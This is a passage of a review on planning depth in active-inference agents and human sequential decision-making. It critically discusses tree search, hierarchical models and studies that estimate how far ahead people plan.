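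Tree search makes planning depth harder to state. After twenty rounds, the tree may reach eight steps along one branch and one step along another, so the agent has a different depth for each future rather than a single T. It searches less deeply into futures that look bad early on. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) uses a similar tree search, with expected free energy as a rough guide at the ends of the branches, to plan further ahead than an exact search can.

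### Planning for what you will know

The policies so far have been fixed lists of actions, such as "look at the cue, then go left". A person would instead plan to look at the cue and then go wherever it pointed. A fixed list can't express this plan, because the second action depends on an observation she hasn't made yet.

Sophisticated inference, which Friston and colleagues proposed, builds this dependence into the score:

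G(o, u) = risk and ambiguity of the next step + average of G(o′, u′)

Here o is the present observation, u the action under consideration, o′ the next observation and u′ the action after it. For each observation that might follow u, the agent works out what it would then believe and how likely it would be to take each action. It averages the scores of those later actions and adds the average to the score of u. Each later score includes an average of still later ones, up to the horizon. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021), a theoretical companion to the experiments by Champion and colleagues, describes this as defining the score backwards from the horizon.

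The difference can be large even at two steps. In Friston and colleagues' T-maze, a reward is worth 2, a punishment is worth −2, and the cue is right 95% of the time. For an agent that doesn't know which arm holds the reward, "cue, then left" has an expected value of zero, because the left arm is equally likely to hold the reward or the punishment. "Cue, then follow it" has an expected value of 1.8. An agent restricted to fixed lists of actions may still visit the cue out of curiosity, like the one-step agent in the cheese-and-shock maze.

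Branching on observations as well as actions makes the tree grow even faster, so Friston and colleagues prune it. In their simulations, the agent stops following a branch when the probability of an action or of its outcome falls below 1/16. They report that a maze with 64 locations and five actions has about 10 billion potential paths at a horizon of four and about a million billion at six, and that their agent usually evaluates several hundred of them. This comparison overstates the saving, because the large numbers count every combination of actions and locations, including jumps across the maze that the agent can't make. If each move has only one possible result, there are just 625 possible action sequences at a horizon of four, so pruning saves little. At six there are 15,625, and pruning is more useful.

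Pruning can also shorten an agent's planning depth without changing T. Suppose a third path costs 3 at the first step and yields a reward of 10 at the fourth, and the only alternative is to stay put. If the agent judges an action by its first step before looking further, this path has a probability of about 0.047. Because that is less than 1/16, the agent prunes the path and never finds the reward, even though its nominal horizon is four.

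Dynamic programming avoids this problem by working backwards from the last step, solving each state once per step no matter how many paths lead to it. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) applies this method to expected free energy as an alternative to the forward search.

When other agents are involved, the number of steps depends on whether their actions are counted. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), the search tree alternates between the agent's own actions and those of another agent, so a tree four actions deep covers only two of the agent's own actions.

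### When a longer horizon helps

In the simulations, a longer horizon helped most when the agent had to accept something bad before getting something good. Friston and colleagues put a simulated rat in an eight-by-eight maze with a target in the centre and mild shocks at some locations. The rat knew where the shocks were and preferred locations closer to the target. With a horizon of one or three moves, it went to the barrier of shocks nearest the target and stayed there, because every short excursion looked worse than staying put. With a horizon of four, it took the shortest route to the centre.

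That route was eight moves long. The rat planned again after every move, and its preferences rose towards the centre, which gave it a rough direction. It therefore had to look ahead only far enough to get past the barrier, not all the way to the target. An observer who took the length of the trip as the rat's planning depth would have got twice the true figure.

Champion and colleagues found the same kind of trap in a maze where no location next to the start was nearer to the exit. The agent failed to escape in all 100 runs with ten or fifteen rounds of tree search, and escaped every time with twenty. Fifteen rounds were enough once they gave it preferences about locations as well as distance from the exit, so better preferences partly made up for less search. Two other mazes needed only ten rounds, and more search did not improve the results.

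The T-maze in *Sophisticated Inference* is the clearest case of a longer horizon sometimes doing worse. The rat had 32 trials of two moves each, and after the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left. With a horizon of two, the rat kept checking the cue and didn't start going straight to the reward until trial 16, whereas with a horizon of one it switched at trial 10. The rat with the shorter horizon was less confident that visiting the cue was worthwhile, so it gave up the unnecessary visits sooner.

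Friston and colleagues then made the cue slightly unpleasant by giving it a penalty of 1. The rat with a horizon of two still visited the cue and switched to the reward at trial 12. The rat with a horizon of one stayed at the start for the whole experiment and received neither punishment nor reward. It stayed because a cue that is right 95% of the time gives a rat that doesn't know where the reward is about 0.49 nats of information, which is less than the penalty. A rat that looks one move further can also count the reward that the information will bring.

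Friston and colleagues present this as a contrast between sophisticated and unsophisticated agents. But their unsophisticated rat plans only one move, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of anticipating one's own beliefs from the benefit of planning a second move. A fairer test would add a rat that plans two moves as a fixed sequence.

These problems are small, and the modellers wrote their rules by hand. Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025), in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, trained an agent to run a simulated workstation in a car factory. The agent switches six machines on and off to save energy without losing much production, and its preferences are about average results over the past eight hours. A single decision hardly changes that average, and chance events such as breakdowns make its effect harder to see. The agent therefore has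 to look far ahead to tell a good decision from a bad one.

To do this without listing policies, Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues gave the agent a neural network that chooses its actions and a model that takes a summary of this network as input. The model predicts the situation 300 decisions later in one jump, and the agent adjusts the network to lower the expected free energy of that prediction. In ten simulated months, the agent saved 12.5% of energy and lost 2.6% of production. Reinforcement learning agents from earlier work, tuned to different balances between the two goals, saved at most 10.9%, with a production loss of 4.8%. The most cautious of them lost only 0.4% of production but saved 2.5% of energy.

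The agent also improved with training when the horizon was 1,000 decisions. This shows that such horizons are workable, but not how much they contribute to the agent's performance. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues say that planning over a short horizon isn't feasible in this factory. That is plausible given the noise, but they argue for it without directly comparing short and long horizons.

It is also hard to say how far ahead 300 decisions reach. The agent makes a decision after each event in the factory, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down, so 300 decisions take less time in a busy shift than in a quiet one. The eight-hour average can span thousands of decisions, so most of the results in the average predicted for step 300 have already happened. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues also think the agent effectively sees beyond its nominal horizon, because the network learns from many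 situations. If they are right, consequences further ahead than T have shaped the agent's behaviour.

Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of horizons, using *JAXbounce*, a game like Pong in which an agent slides a bat sideways to meet a falling ball. At every step, which lasts a sixtieth of a second, the agent draws 300 random plans, predicts where each would leave the bat and the ball, and carries out the first action of the best plan. The researchers compared horizons of 20, 60 and 100 steps (a third of a second, one second and 1.67 seconds), though their description of the set-up gives the shortest as 10 steps. They used three levels of difficulty and eight levels of noise, with 30 trials for each combination.

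Agents with longer horizons worked out earlier where the ball was going and moved the bat into place in advance, so they caught more balls than agents with shorter horizons. The gap was widest at the hardest level, where the ball fell at an angle and at an unknown speed. This is probably because no plan lasting a third of a second ends in a catch while the ball is still high up, so all the plans score about equally well. By the time their scores differ, the bat may be too far away. Kaul and colleagues left epistemic value out of the score in these runs, so curiosity can't account for the improvement.

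The number of random plans stayed at 300 at every horizon, so they covered a smaller share of the possibilities as plans got longer. This should have put longer horizons at a disadvantage, but looking further ahead evidently made up for the less thorough search, at least up to 100 steps.

A longer horizon can also hurt an agent whose model is wrong. If the outcome at the end of path B never arrives, the agent with T = 4 still takes B 88% of the time and gets nothing for it, while the agents with shorter horizons usually take A and collect their 1. Kaul and colleagues tested a milder kind of error. In their main comparison, the agents assumed that their observations were almost free of noise. Longer horizons still helped, even though this assumption was true at only one of the eight noise levels. But those agents had the right model of how the ball moves. An error in that model would grow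 with every step of the prediction, and the experiments don't show how long a horizon would then be worth having.

Even with a perfect model, an agent that plans in steps of a sixtieth of a second can't plan very far ahead. With a horizon of 100 steps, the JAXbounce agent runs its model 4.5 million times in a trial of two and a half seconds. Planning one minute ahead would take 3,600 steps and, with the same number of plans, 162 million runs. A model with slower upper levels could cover that minute in far fewer steps.

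## How hierarchical models lengthen the horizon

In a hierarchical model, the upper levels cover long events in a few steps, and the lower levels fill in the details of the current event. People presumably plan in a similar way. Someone visiting a friend decides which train to catch long before working out each step they take to reach it.

In *Deep temporal models and active inference*, Friston, Rosch and colleagues (2017) built a hierarchical model by stacking decision processes, each with its own hidden states and transition tables. One transition at an upper level spans a whole sequence at the level below. They compare this to a clock, whose second hand completes a full circle for every tick of the minute hand.

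At the start of each cycle, the current state of the upper level sets the starting beliefs of the level below, through a table that gives the probability of each lower starting state for each upper state. The agent then acts and observes as the lower level runs through its sequence. What the agent has inferred by the end serves as evidence for the upper level, as an observation would. The upper level revises its beliefs, makes one transition, and sets the starting beliefs for the next sequence.

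Upper states can also set the preferences of the level below. This changes which policies score well there, and so what the agent does.

### A reader with two timescales

Friston and colleagues demonstrated the model with a simulation of reading, in which small pictures stand in for letters. A "word" is a square with four quadrants, each containing a bird, a cat, some seeds or nothing. A bird next to a cat means "flee", a bird next to seeds means "feed", and another arrangement of bird and seeds means "wait". The simulated reader's model includes six possible sentences of four words each. The reader has to decide whether a sentence tells a happy or a sad story, which depends on its last two words.

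The lower level of her model deals with a single word. Each of its steps lasts about 256 milliseconds, roughly the time between eye movements, and her only action there is to choose which quadrant to look at. The upper level deals with the sentence, and her actions there are to move to the next word or to declare the story happy or sad.

In the trial that Friston and colleagues describe, the simulated agent saw a cat at its first look and immediately inferred that the first word was "flee". The second word took two looks. Both quadrants were empty, which ruled out "flee" and left "wait", since every sentence in the agent's model had one of those two words in second place. Two sentences remained possible until the agent found seeds in the last word and correctly declared the story happy. The trial took about three and a half simulated seconds. The agent had looked at fewer than half of the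 sixteen quadrants, and it was certain that the first word contained a bird it had never observed.

Her only preference was at the upper level, where she treated being told she was wrong as more than 50 times less probable than any other outcome. Without this aversion, she could have guessed straight away and used the feedback to find out what kind of story it was. She had no preferences at the lower level, so she chose where to look out of curiosity alone.

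Although the paper calls the reader's model temporally deep, she planned only one look ahead at the lower level and one word ahead at the upper level. At both levels, the policies she compared differed only in the next action. Her beliefs, however, covered the whole sentence, including words she had yet to reach.

Friston and colleagues also compared the simulation with electrical recordings from the brain. When they made the form of the last word unexpected, the simulated activity changed briefly, with a peak at about 170 milliseconds. When they made the whole sentence improbable, the change lasted longer. Both resemble known brain responses to surprising events. This somewhat supports the idea that the brain revises its beliefs on several timescales, but the comparison concerns only the shape of the responses and doesn't show that people use such a hierarchy to plan.

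### Sixty-four forks in the path

A hierarchy saves the most work when each level plans several steps ahead. Three levels that each plan four steps ahead span 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the lowest-level steps. Suppose a hiker is setting out for four days. Each day has four stretches, and each stretch has four forks where she can go left or right. She also has two options for each stretch, such as the woods or the riverbank, and two for each day, such as the valley or the ridge.

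| Level | One step | Four steps cover | Policies she compares at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | a day | the whole hike | 16 |
| Middle | a stretch | a day | 16 |
| Bottom | a fork | a stretch | 16 |

A flat search would consider 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, sequences of turns. At a millisecond each, that would take about 585 million years. With the hierarchy, she compares 48 policies before she sets out. If she plans each later day and stretch when she comes to it, she compares 16 + 64 + 256 = 336 policies over the whole hike, which would take about a third of a second.

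Each added level makes her plans reach four times as far and adds only 16 comparisons before the first step. Six levels would span 4,096 steps, or just over a minute if each step lasted a sixtieth of a second. This assumes she already has good tables for the upper levels. Someone has to specify or learn what a day on the ridge leads to, whereas a flat search would work it out from the individual forks.

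In exchange, she loses fine detail about distant events. On the first morning, her plan for day four may include the ridge but not which way to turn at three in the afternoon. She can usually decide such things when she gets there, but the missing detail does harm when a small early choice has a late effect. Suppose that only the left fork on day one passes a shop selling gas for her stove, and that she will run out on day four. If the top level records only whether she spent the day in the valley or on the ridge, it treats the two forks as equivalent, and she may go right. A flat search would find the problem. A modeller could add "has gas" to the top-level states, but would have to know in advance that gas would matter.

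The hiker's planning depth is four at every level, four days at the top and four forks at the bottom. She never compares sequences of more than four turns, so it would be misleading to say that she plans 64 forks ahead.

### Three kinds of depth

Such models can be "deep" in at least three ways. *Deep Hybrid Models* (Priorelli and Stoianov, 2025) distinguishes factorial, hierarchical and temporal depth, following earlier work by Friston and others. A model has factorial depth if it describes a situation through separate factors that combine to produce what the agent observes. The reader's lower level has four factors: the word, the quadrant she is looking at, whether the pictures are flipped vertically, and whether they are flipped horizontally. With three words, four quadrants and two settings for each flip, there are 48 combinations.

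A model has hierarchical depth when its upper levels change more slowly than its lower ones, and temporal depth when it represents the future. The simulated reader has two hierarchical levels and some factorial depth, but it plans only one step ahead at each level.

Priorelli and Stoianov work with hybrid models, in which a discrete planner directs continuous movements. Friston and colleagues had used a similar arrangement in a second version of the reading simulation, where the discrete levels predict where the reader will look next and a continuous level moves her eyes there. In hybrid models, temporal depth also refers to how many orders of motion the continuous model represents, such as an object's position, velocity and acceleration. Each added order improves the estimate of where the object is heading, but it doesn't add to planning depth because estimating a path doesn't involve comparing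 actions.

Hierarchical depth also takes two forms here. One hierarchy separates the slow plan from the fast movements, and the other follows the body from the shoulder to the hand. Priorelli and Stoianov point out that errors in predicting the hand's motion have less and less effect further up the arm, so the second hierarchy also separates timescales. But an extra joint would add a level to this hierarchy without making the agent look further ahead.

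A simulated arm with four joints has to pick up a moving tool, then touch a moving ball with the tool's far end. The discrete planner represents whether the arm is at the tool, at the ball or at neither, and whether it has grasped the tool. Its transition table allows the arm to reach the ball only after grasping the tool. In one trial, the agent picked up the tool after about 350 movement steps and reached the ball after about 800, so a two-part plan covered about 800 steps of movement.

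It is less clear how long one step of this planner lasts. The agent reconsidered its plan every ten movement steps, but took 350 movement steps to reach for the tool. The plan therefore has many more steps if each replanning interval counts as one than if each subgoal does.

The arm completed the task reliably when the tool and ball were still or slow, but did worse when the ball moved fast. Priorelli and Stoianov varied the objects' speeds but not the number of levels or the length of the plans, so the experiments show that the arrangement works but not how much the hierarchy contributes.

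### Learning longer events

In these simulations, the modellers decided what the upper levels would represent. *From pixels to planning* (2025) describes renormalising generative models, which learn their own levels from recordings. The name comes from a technique in physics that replaces a detailed description with a coarser one while keeping the properties of interest.

The procedure divides a sequence into pairs of successive states and gives every distinct pair its own state one level up. It then repeats this on the resulting sequence, which is half as long. A state at the second level covers two of the lowest steps, a state at the third covers four, and so on. Each upper state generates the starting state below it and the path the lower states take from there.

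A four-level model trained on eight seconds of birdsong learned top-level events lasting about a second each, and then generated 32 seconds of song. Another model, trained on a two-minute piano recording, learned 16 events, each one bar of music. It also learned that the last bar could lead back to the first or the eighth.

These models can keep predicting for as long as someone runs them, but they have no actions to compare, so their planning depth is zero regardless of the song's length.

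The researchers gave a similar model some control in a simplified game of Pong. They kept 1,024 of 21,280 frames of random play, choosing only stretches from one hit of the ball to the next without a miss. The model had three levels, and its top level contained 233 distinct events, each lasting four game steps. Each event could lead to at most three others.

The agent assumed it could control which top-level event came next. It worked backwards from the events that contained a hit to find those from which it could still reach one. From nearly all of them, it could reach a hit within six events, or 24 game steps. The chosen event then set the predictions at the levels below, down to the position of the paddle on the screen, and the agent moved the paddle to make that prediction come true.

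The agent appears to care about hitting the ball for two reasons. It searches for events that contain a hit, and the researchers had removed every miss from its training data, so its model could predict only successful play. An agent that just acted out such predictions might play well without preferring hits to misses. Anyone inferring preferences from the agent's play would have to know how the researchers selected its training data.

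The researchers describe the models as brittle because the models can't recognise or respond to unfamiliar events. In a second game, based on Breakout, the agent sometimes missed the ball and recovered only when it recognised an event that led to a hit. The researchers also chose not to benchmark the models against other methods. The Pong agent shows that a model can learn events long enough to be useful for planning, but it learns only events it has already experienced, so the longer horizon is of little use in a new situation.

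### Choosing how to choose

An upper level can influence the level below without giving it a subgoal. Marković, Goschke and Kiebel (2020) simulated agents whose upper level controlled how strongly the lower level favored exploration (*Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference over a hierarchy*).

The agents played segments of five trials. In each trial they chose one of four options, which could yield a red point, a blue point or nothing, and they succeeded if they ended the segment with at least four points of one colour. The probabilities changed every five segments without warning. One option always yielded a point in three of the six possible contexts and never did in the other three. An agent could find out which group it was in by trying that option, but because it needed four points from five trials, it could waste only one choice.

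At the lower level, an agent compared sequences of up to five choices. At the upper level, it chose how much weight to give epistemic value during the next segment, preferring weights that made success there more likely. Marković and colleagues ran 100 of these adaptive agents and compared them with agents that were always curious and agents that pursued only reward.

The adaptive agents did about as well as the curious ones where curiosity helped. Where it didn't, they did only slightly better than the curious agents and much worse than the reward-seeking ones. Many never learned to suppress their curiosity, partly because they expected a one-in-five chance that the context would change after each segment.

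Marković and colleagues then gave the agents a more accurate expectation of how long a context would last, around five segments. Now 90 of the 100 learned to suppress curiosity where it didn't help, and began adjusting it before seeing any result from the new context. Half of them succeeded in at least 80% of segments, a larger share than in either of the other types.

These agents used predictions at the slower upper level to guide choices at the faster lower level, but they didn't care about distant segments. Their beliefs allowed a context to last up to 20 segments, or 100 trials, but at the upper level they valued success only in the next five trials. Marković and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes little use of its hierarchy so far, and suggest that a later version could plan across a series of contexts.

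### When a slow level extends concern

A slow upper level extends an agent's concern only if the preferences or policies at that level affect the choices below. In the fork from the flat model, path A still brings an outcome worth 1 at step 1, but path B now brings its outcome worth 3 at step 10. Plans at the lower level cover four steps, so an agent with only that level takes B with a probability of 0.269. If the agent also has an upper level where each step covers four lower ones, a four-step plan at that level reaches step 16.

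| What the upper level does | Probability that the agent takes B |
|---|---|
| Predicts the outcome at step 10 | 0.269 |
| Also has a preference for it, but sends nothing down | 0.269 |
| Compares the paths and adds a weak preference below for entering B, worth 0.5 | 0.378 |
| Compares the paths and adds a stronger preference below for entering B, worth 2 | 0.731 |

In the last two rows, the agent has a horizon of concern of ten steps, even though its lower level plans at most four steps ahead. If the agent became indifferent to the outcome at step 10, the upper level would no longer add a preference for entering B, and the probability of entering B would fall back to 0.269. When the link is weak, the agent usually takes A, even though its model extends to the better outcome and it prefers that outcome.

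Predictions at an upper level can change behaviour without extending how far ahead the agent cares. If the hiker knows that it is the rainy season, she expects rain within the hour and puts on her jacket. Her slow belief about the season affects what she does only because she wants to stay dry during the next hour. To test whether the upper level's preferences also affect behaviour, a modeller can change them while holding its predictions fixed and see whether the lower level's choices change.

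The reader passes this test. Without her aversion to being wrong, she might give a verdict at the first word and make no further eye movements. The birdsong model can't pass because it makes no choices. Beni and Friston's claim that nested levels don't by themselves amount to agency holds here too.

Anyone who describes a hierarchical model should therefore report, for each level, how long a step lasts in real time, whether the level has actions and whether it has preferences, along with the number of steps over which it compares policies. For the simulations in this section, the report might look like this:

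| Simulation and level | Length of a step | Actions | Preferences | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, word | 256 milliseconds | where to look | none | 1 |
| Reading, sentence | one or two looks | next word, or a verdict | not to be wrong | 1 |
| Birdsong, top level | about 1 second | none | none | 0 |
| Pong, top level | 4 game steps | which event comes next | hits | up to 6 |
| Points task, trial | 1 trial | which option to take | four points of one colour | up to 5 |
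| Points task, segment | 5 trials | how curious to be | success in the segment | 1 |

Until someone converts the durations in game steps and trials into seconds, the table can't show whether the Pong agent or the agent collecting points looks further ahead.

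## Estimating planning depth from choices

Researchers cannot observe a person's planning depth, T, directly, so they estimate it by finding the value that makes the person's observed choices most probable. Psychologists have done this for people playing board games, steering imaginary spaceships and searching mazes. Their estimates are mostly between two and six steps, though a step means something different in each study.

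### From choices to a depth

At the fork between a small early outcome on path A and a larger one four steps along path B, an agent with a precision of 1 takes B with probability 0.881 if it plans four steps ahead and 0.269 if it plans less far. Suppose a woman comes to this fork ten times and takes B eight times. The likelihood of a planner is the probability it gives to her actual choices:

Four steps: 0.881⁸ × 0.119² ≈ 0.0051

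Fewer than four steps: 0.269⁸ × 0.731² ≈ 0.000015

Her choices are about 350 times more probable if she plans four steps ahead. But this calculation assumes her precision is known, and usually it has to be estimated too. A short-sighted planner prefers A, so it fits her choices best with a precision of zero, which means choosing at random and gives a likelihood of 0.00098. The four-step planner fits best with a precision of 0.69, which gives 0.0067. The evidence now favours the deeper planner by only about seven to one, because some of the choices that looked like foresight could have been luck.

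A researcher also can't tell a depth of one from a depth of three, or a depth of four from forty, using only one fork. That takes many forks, with the larger outcome at different distances.

A planner with more adjustable settings will tend to fit better by accident, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable settings, n is the number of choices and L is the likelihood. A lower score is better. With ten choices, an extra setting adds 2.3 to the score, so it is worth including only if it makes the choices more than three times as probable. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* uses this criterion to compare four planners, which differ in whether they ignore improbable outcomes and whether they discount them. Each planner gives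 its own estimate of depth. Researchers can also use cross-validation, fitting each planner to part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

The comparison should also include simple rules that involve no planning. *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* reports that an optimal planner with a horizon of five steps explained some of what the best such rule left unexplained in the choices of 28 people.

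### Choices that tell planners apart

Estimating planning depth requires choices on which planners of different depths disagree. Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015) designed a task to provide such choices in *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*. Disks of different sizes scrolled down a touchscreen in a triangular grid of twelve rows. Participants moved up the grid by touching one of the two disks just above the last one they had touched, and larger disks earned more points. Someone who looks one row ahead at disks worth 64 and 16 points takes the 64. If the 16 leads to an 81 and the 64 leads only to another 16, someone who looks two rows ahead takes the smaller disk first and earns 97 points instead of 80.

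To produce many such cases, a program started with random disks and repeatedly changed their sizes, mostly keeping changes that made different planners take different paths. This roughly halved the overlap between the planners. Six people, including two of the paper's authors, then went through 100 grids at each combination of two scrolling speeds and two penalties for missing a disk.

Snider and colleagues estimated how many rows ahead people looked and how many rows they climbed before planning again. At the slow speed, two planners matched people's scores equally well. One looked four rows ahead and replanned at every row. The other looked five rows ahead and replanned every three or four rows, or every five according to the paper's discussion. At the fast speed, the matching planners either looked two rows ahead and replanned constantly, or looked three rows ahead and replanned only when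 the plan ran out.

Snider and colleagues conclude that people trade planning depth against frequent replanning, but the scores are weak evidence for this. On these grids, looking further ahead generally raises a planner's score and replanning less often lowers it, so almost any score will match a series of planners in which greater depth goes with rarer replanning. A person who never changed strategy would produce the same pattern. When the researchers matched individual moves instead of total scores, the matches in the middle of the grid were mostly planners that replanned at every row.

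They also argue that the matching planners do similar amounts of work. A planner that adds up every path does about (d + 1) × 2ᵈ / r additions per row, where d is its depth and r is the number of rows between plans. At the fast speed, the two planners do 12 and 11 additions per row. At the slow speed, the first does 80 and the second does 48 if it replans every four rows. A fixed budget of mental effort is plausible, but these figures don't establish it.

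The estimated depth also depended on the analysis. Snider and colleagues give averages of 5.0 rows at the slow speed and 3.5 at the fast one, but when they counted only moves that matched a single depth, the averages were 3.3 and 2.8. Depth was lower at the fast speed in both analyses, so the study is better evidence that people look less far ahead under time pressure than for any particular number of rows. Reaction times are consistent with this. People sped up towards the end of the grid, at about the row where fewer rows remained than their estimated depth.

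### Recovering a known depth

A researcher can test the method on simulated agents. If it estimates a depth of three for agents built to plan two steps ahead, it is unreliable for people too. Snider and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated player that picked a random depth at every row, and recovered its average depth to within about a tenth of a row.

The check matters even more when one group's choices are noisier than another's. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* (Steffen, Marković and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 people aged 17 to 38 with 27 people aged 61 to 75. Each participant flew a spaceship around 100 small planetary systems, trying to gain fuel, and had two or three actions in each system. Each action was either a flight to the next planet, which used two units of fuel, or a jump to a more distant one, which used five. Some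 planets gave fuel on arrival. Jumps missed their target either 10% or 50% of the time.

The model contains three planners, with depths of one, two and three actions. Each chooses according to

P(jump) = σ(β[Q(jump) − Q(move)] + θ)

where Q is the fuel the planner expects to gain over the actions within its depth, and σ turns the result into a probability. A low β means noisy choices, and θ is a general liking for jumps. Steffen and colleagues worked out how much weight each planner deserved from the first action in each system, since they assumed people did most of their planning before it.

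The younger group had a mean planning depth of 2.1, and the older group had a mean of 1.8. The older group also had a lower β (1.1 compared with 1.8) and earned a smaller share of the possible points (38% compared with 58%). The difference in depth remained after the researchers controlled for working memory, processing speed and decision time.

Noisy choices can look short-sighted, so noise could make the older group seem to plan less far ahead than it did. Steffen and colleagues simulated players with the fitted settings, including noise, and the method accurately recovered both the settings and the planning depths. This is good evidence that the method can separate noise from depth if people plan like one of its three planners, but it can't show that they do. Steffen and colleagues point out that an older player who misremembered the jump pattern could plan three actions ahead and still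 make the choices of a shallower planner. *Forward Planning in a Population‐Based Alcohol Use Disorder Sample* applies the same three-planner method to people with and without a drinking problem, so the same caution would apply there.

### Practice and deeper search

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studies a game that gives experts much more room to show their skill than the little that three actions allow. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

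Van Opheusden and colleagues' model gives each position a quick score by counting patterns of pieces. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line of play that looks best so far and dropping moves that look bad. It also misses some patterns at random, as an inattentive player would. No setting in the model fixes its depth. The researchers fit the model's settings to a player's moves, use the fitted model to build trees, and define planning depth as the length of the best line of play in a tree.

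Thirty people played five sessions against the computer. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they missed fewer patterns. Their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, depth also rose and oversights fell with practice. Slower play could not explain the increase in depth in either group.

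Van Opheusden and colleagues then tested whether their measure responds to the time allowed for each move, which ought to change planning. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and their estimated depth rose with the time allowed. They didn't play better with more time, apparently because they also missed more patterns. Ten others played while a camera tracked their eyes, and the squares they looked at resembled those the model searched, including squares on branches up to seven moves deep. Few studies of planning depth have this much evidence beyond the choices themselves.

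The trend in estimated depth is more reliable than the absolute estimate. The model fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players say they plan and more than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Errors in the model's scores add up along a line of play, so it plans the later moves only loosely. It also stops searching at random, often after further search no longer affects its choice. The agent at the fork with T = 40 and a horizon of concern of 4 is an extreme case of this unnecessary search.

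This well-tested model predicted 41% of people's moves in games against each other, which is far better than chance but still leaves much of their behaviour unexplained. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains neural networks on a very large set of games to estimate how well any model could predict people's moves, given how inconsistent people are. Researchers can then compare the best model with that estimate as well as with its rivals.

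Deep planning in this game also seems to be specific to people who know it. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* bases its expert model on these players' average search size, which corresponds to a depth of about five, and contrasts it with a simpler, shallower model of how people reason about a game that is new to them.

### Does depth follow the problem?

People might also plan only as far as a problem requires. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, tested this with a phone game. Players drag a finger across a grid to collect every gem without passing through any point twice. They can backtrack out of a dead end, but they have only 60 seconds for each problem and earn more points for faster solutions. The researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed the 65 who tried at least 80 of the 90 problems.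 The smallest grids had four or five gems and the largest had eight.

Their planner finds the shortest path that collects the next n gems, follows it, and plans again from there. If several paths are equally short, it picks one at random. It can't backtrack, so a dead end ends its attempt. With n = 1, it heads for the nearest gem. A problem "requires" a depth of five if the planner sometimes solves it with n = 5 and never with a smaller n.

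Eluchans and colleagues ran eight versions of the planner, with n from 1 to 8, 500 times each on every problem to estimate the probability of collecting one gem, two gems and so on before getting stuck. They compared these probabilities with the number of gems participants collected before they first backtracked. In each of the eight groups of problems, the version with the minimum required depth was most often the best fit. Across all 90 problems, a planner that always used the minimum required depth also ranked better than any planner with a fixed depth. Eluchans and colleagues conclude that people adapt their planning to the task.

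Although it is a little worrying that the planners that fitted best were also used to sort the problems, the result could have been different. If everyone had always planned three gems ahead, they would have reached the same dead ends as the depth-three planner on the harder problems, and that planner would have fitted best there too.

But the sorting could still bias the comparison. On any problem, planners below the required depth never succeed, and a planner that considers all the gems at once always does. A planner with exactly the required depth succeeds at least sometimes, but it may also fail because it chooses randomly between equally short paths. Suppose an eight-gem problem requires a depth of three, and some people solve it at the first attempt while others get stuck after five gems. The depth-two planner can't account for the successes, and the depth-eight planner can't account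 for the failures. If the depth-three planner sometimes collects eight gems and sometimes five, it will fit better than either, even if everybody tried to plan all eight gems ahead and some made mistakes.

As a check, Eluchans and colleagues gave each planner some probability of moving at random, so that the deep planners could make mistakes. These noisier planners fitted people's choices better. The minimum-depth planner still fitted best most often within the groups, but over the whole set of problems its ranking was no longer distinguishable from that of a planner that always looked eight gems ahead. This would be expected if part of the original result arose because the deep planners could not make mistakes.

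Two other findings in the paper weaken the conclusion. Viewing time didn't vary significantly with required depth, though people would presumably study a grid for longer if they planned further ahead on it. All eight planners take the shortest path, but the shortest path was the worst of seven predictors of which points people passed through. People preferred well-connected points, which Eluchans and colleagues relate to empowerment.

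A researcher could easily test this suspicion by simulating players who always plan eight gems ahead but occasionally make mistakes, then running the original analysis on the simulated data. If the analysis classified these players as adaptive planners, the result for people would be little evidence that they plan adaptively. It would also help to fit the order in which people collect the gems, not only the number. Until then, people's first attempts seem compatible both with adaptive planning and with deep planning that goes wrong more often on harder problems.

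### A short horizon or a steep discount

The planners so far stop at some point. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, represent limited depth with a discount instead. Their participants searched mazes for an exit hidden in one of several rooms and tried to reach it in as few steps as possible. The cost of going to a room next is

C = s + pe + γ(1 − p)C′

where s is the number of steps to the room, p is the probability that the exit is there, e is the average number of further steps to the exit if it is, C′ is the lowest cost of carrying on if it isn't, and γ is the discount factor.

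Suppose two rooms are equally likely to hide the exit. Both are five steps from the start and ten steps from each other. Once inside the right room, an agent would need an average of one more step to reach the exit if the room is compact and four more if it is long.

| γ | Cost of trying the compact room first | Cost of trying the long room first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
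| 0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Only a planner that discounts has a reason to prefer the compact room. When Kryven and colleagues showed people a maze like this in two orientations, 71% tried the compact room first in one orientation and 68% in the other. In the first of their two experiments, with 116 people and 40 mazes, the discounting planner also predicted choices much better than the non-discounting one.

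Kryven and colleagues justify treating γ as depth by imagining a planner that may stop thinking at each step. If it continues with a probability of 0.8 each time, it gives later steps, on average, the same weights as a discount of 0.8. In an endless search, it would get an average of about four steps past the first. But, as at the fork, the same choices could come from someone who thinks the whole search through and cares less about later effort. A planner with a firm cut-off after the first room is a third possibility, since it also prefers the compact room (last row of the table).

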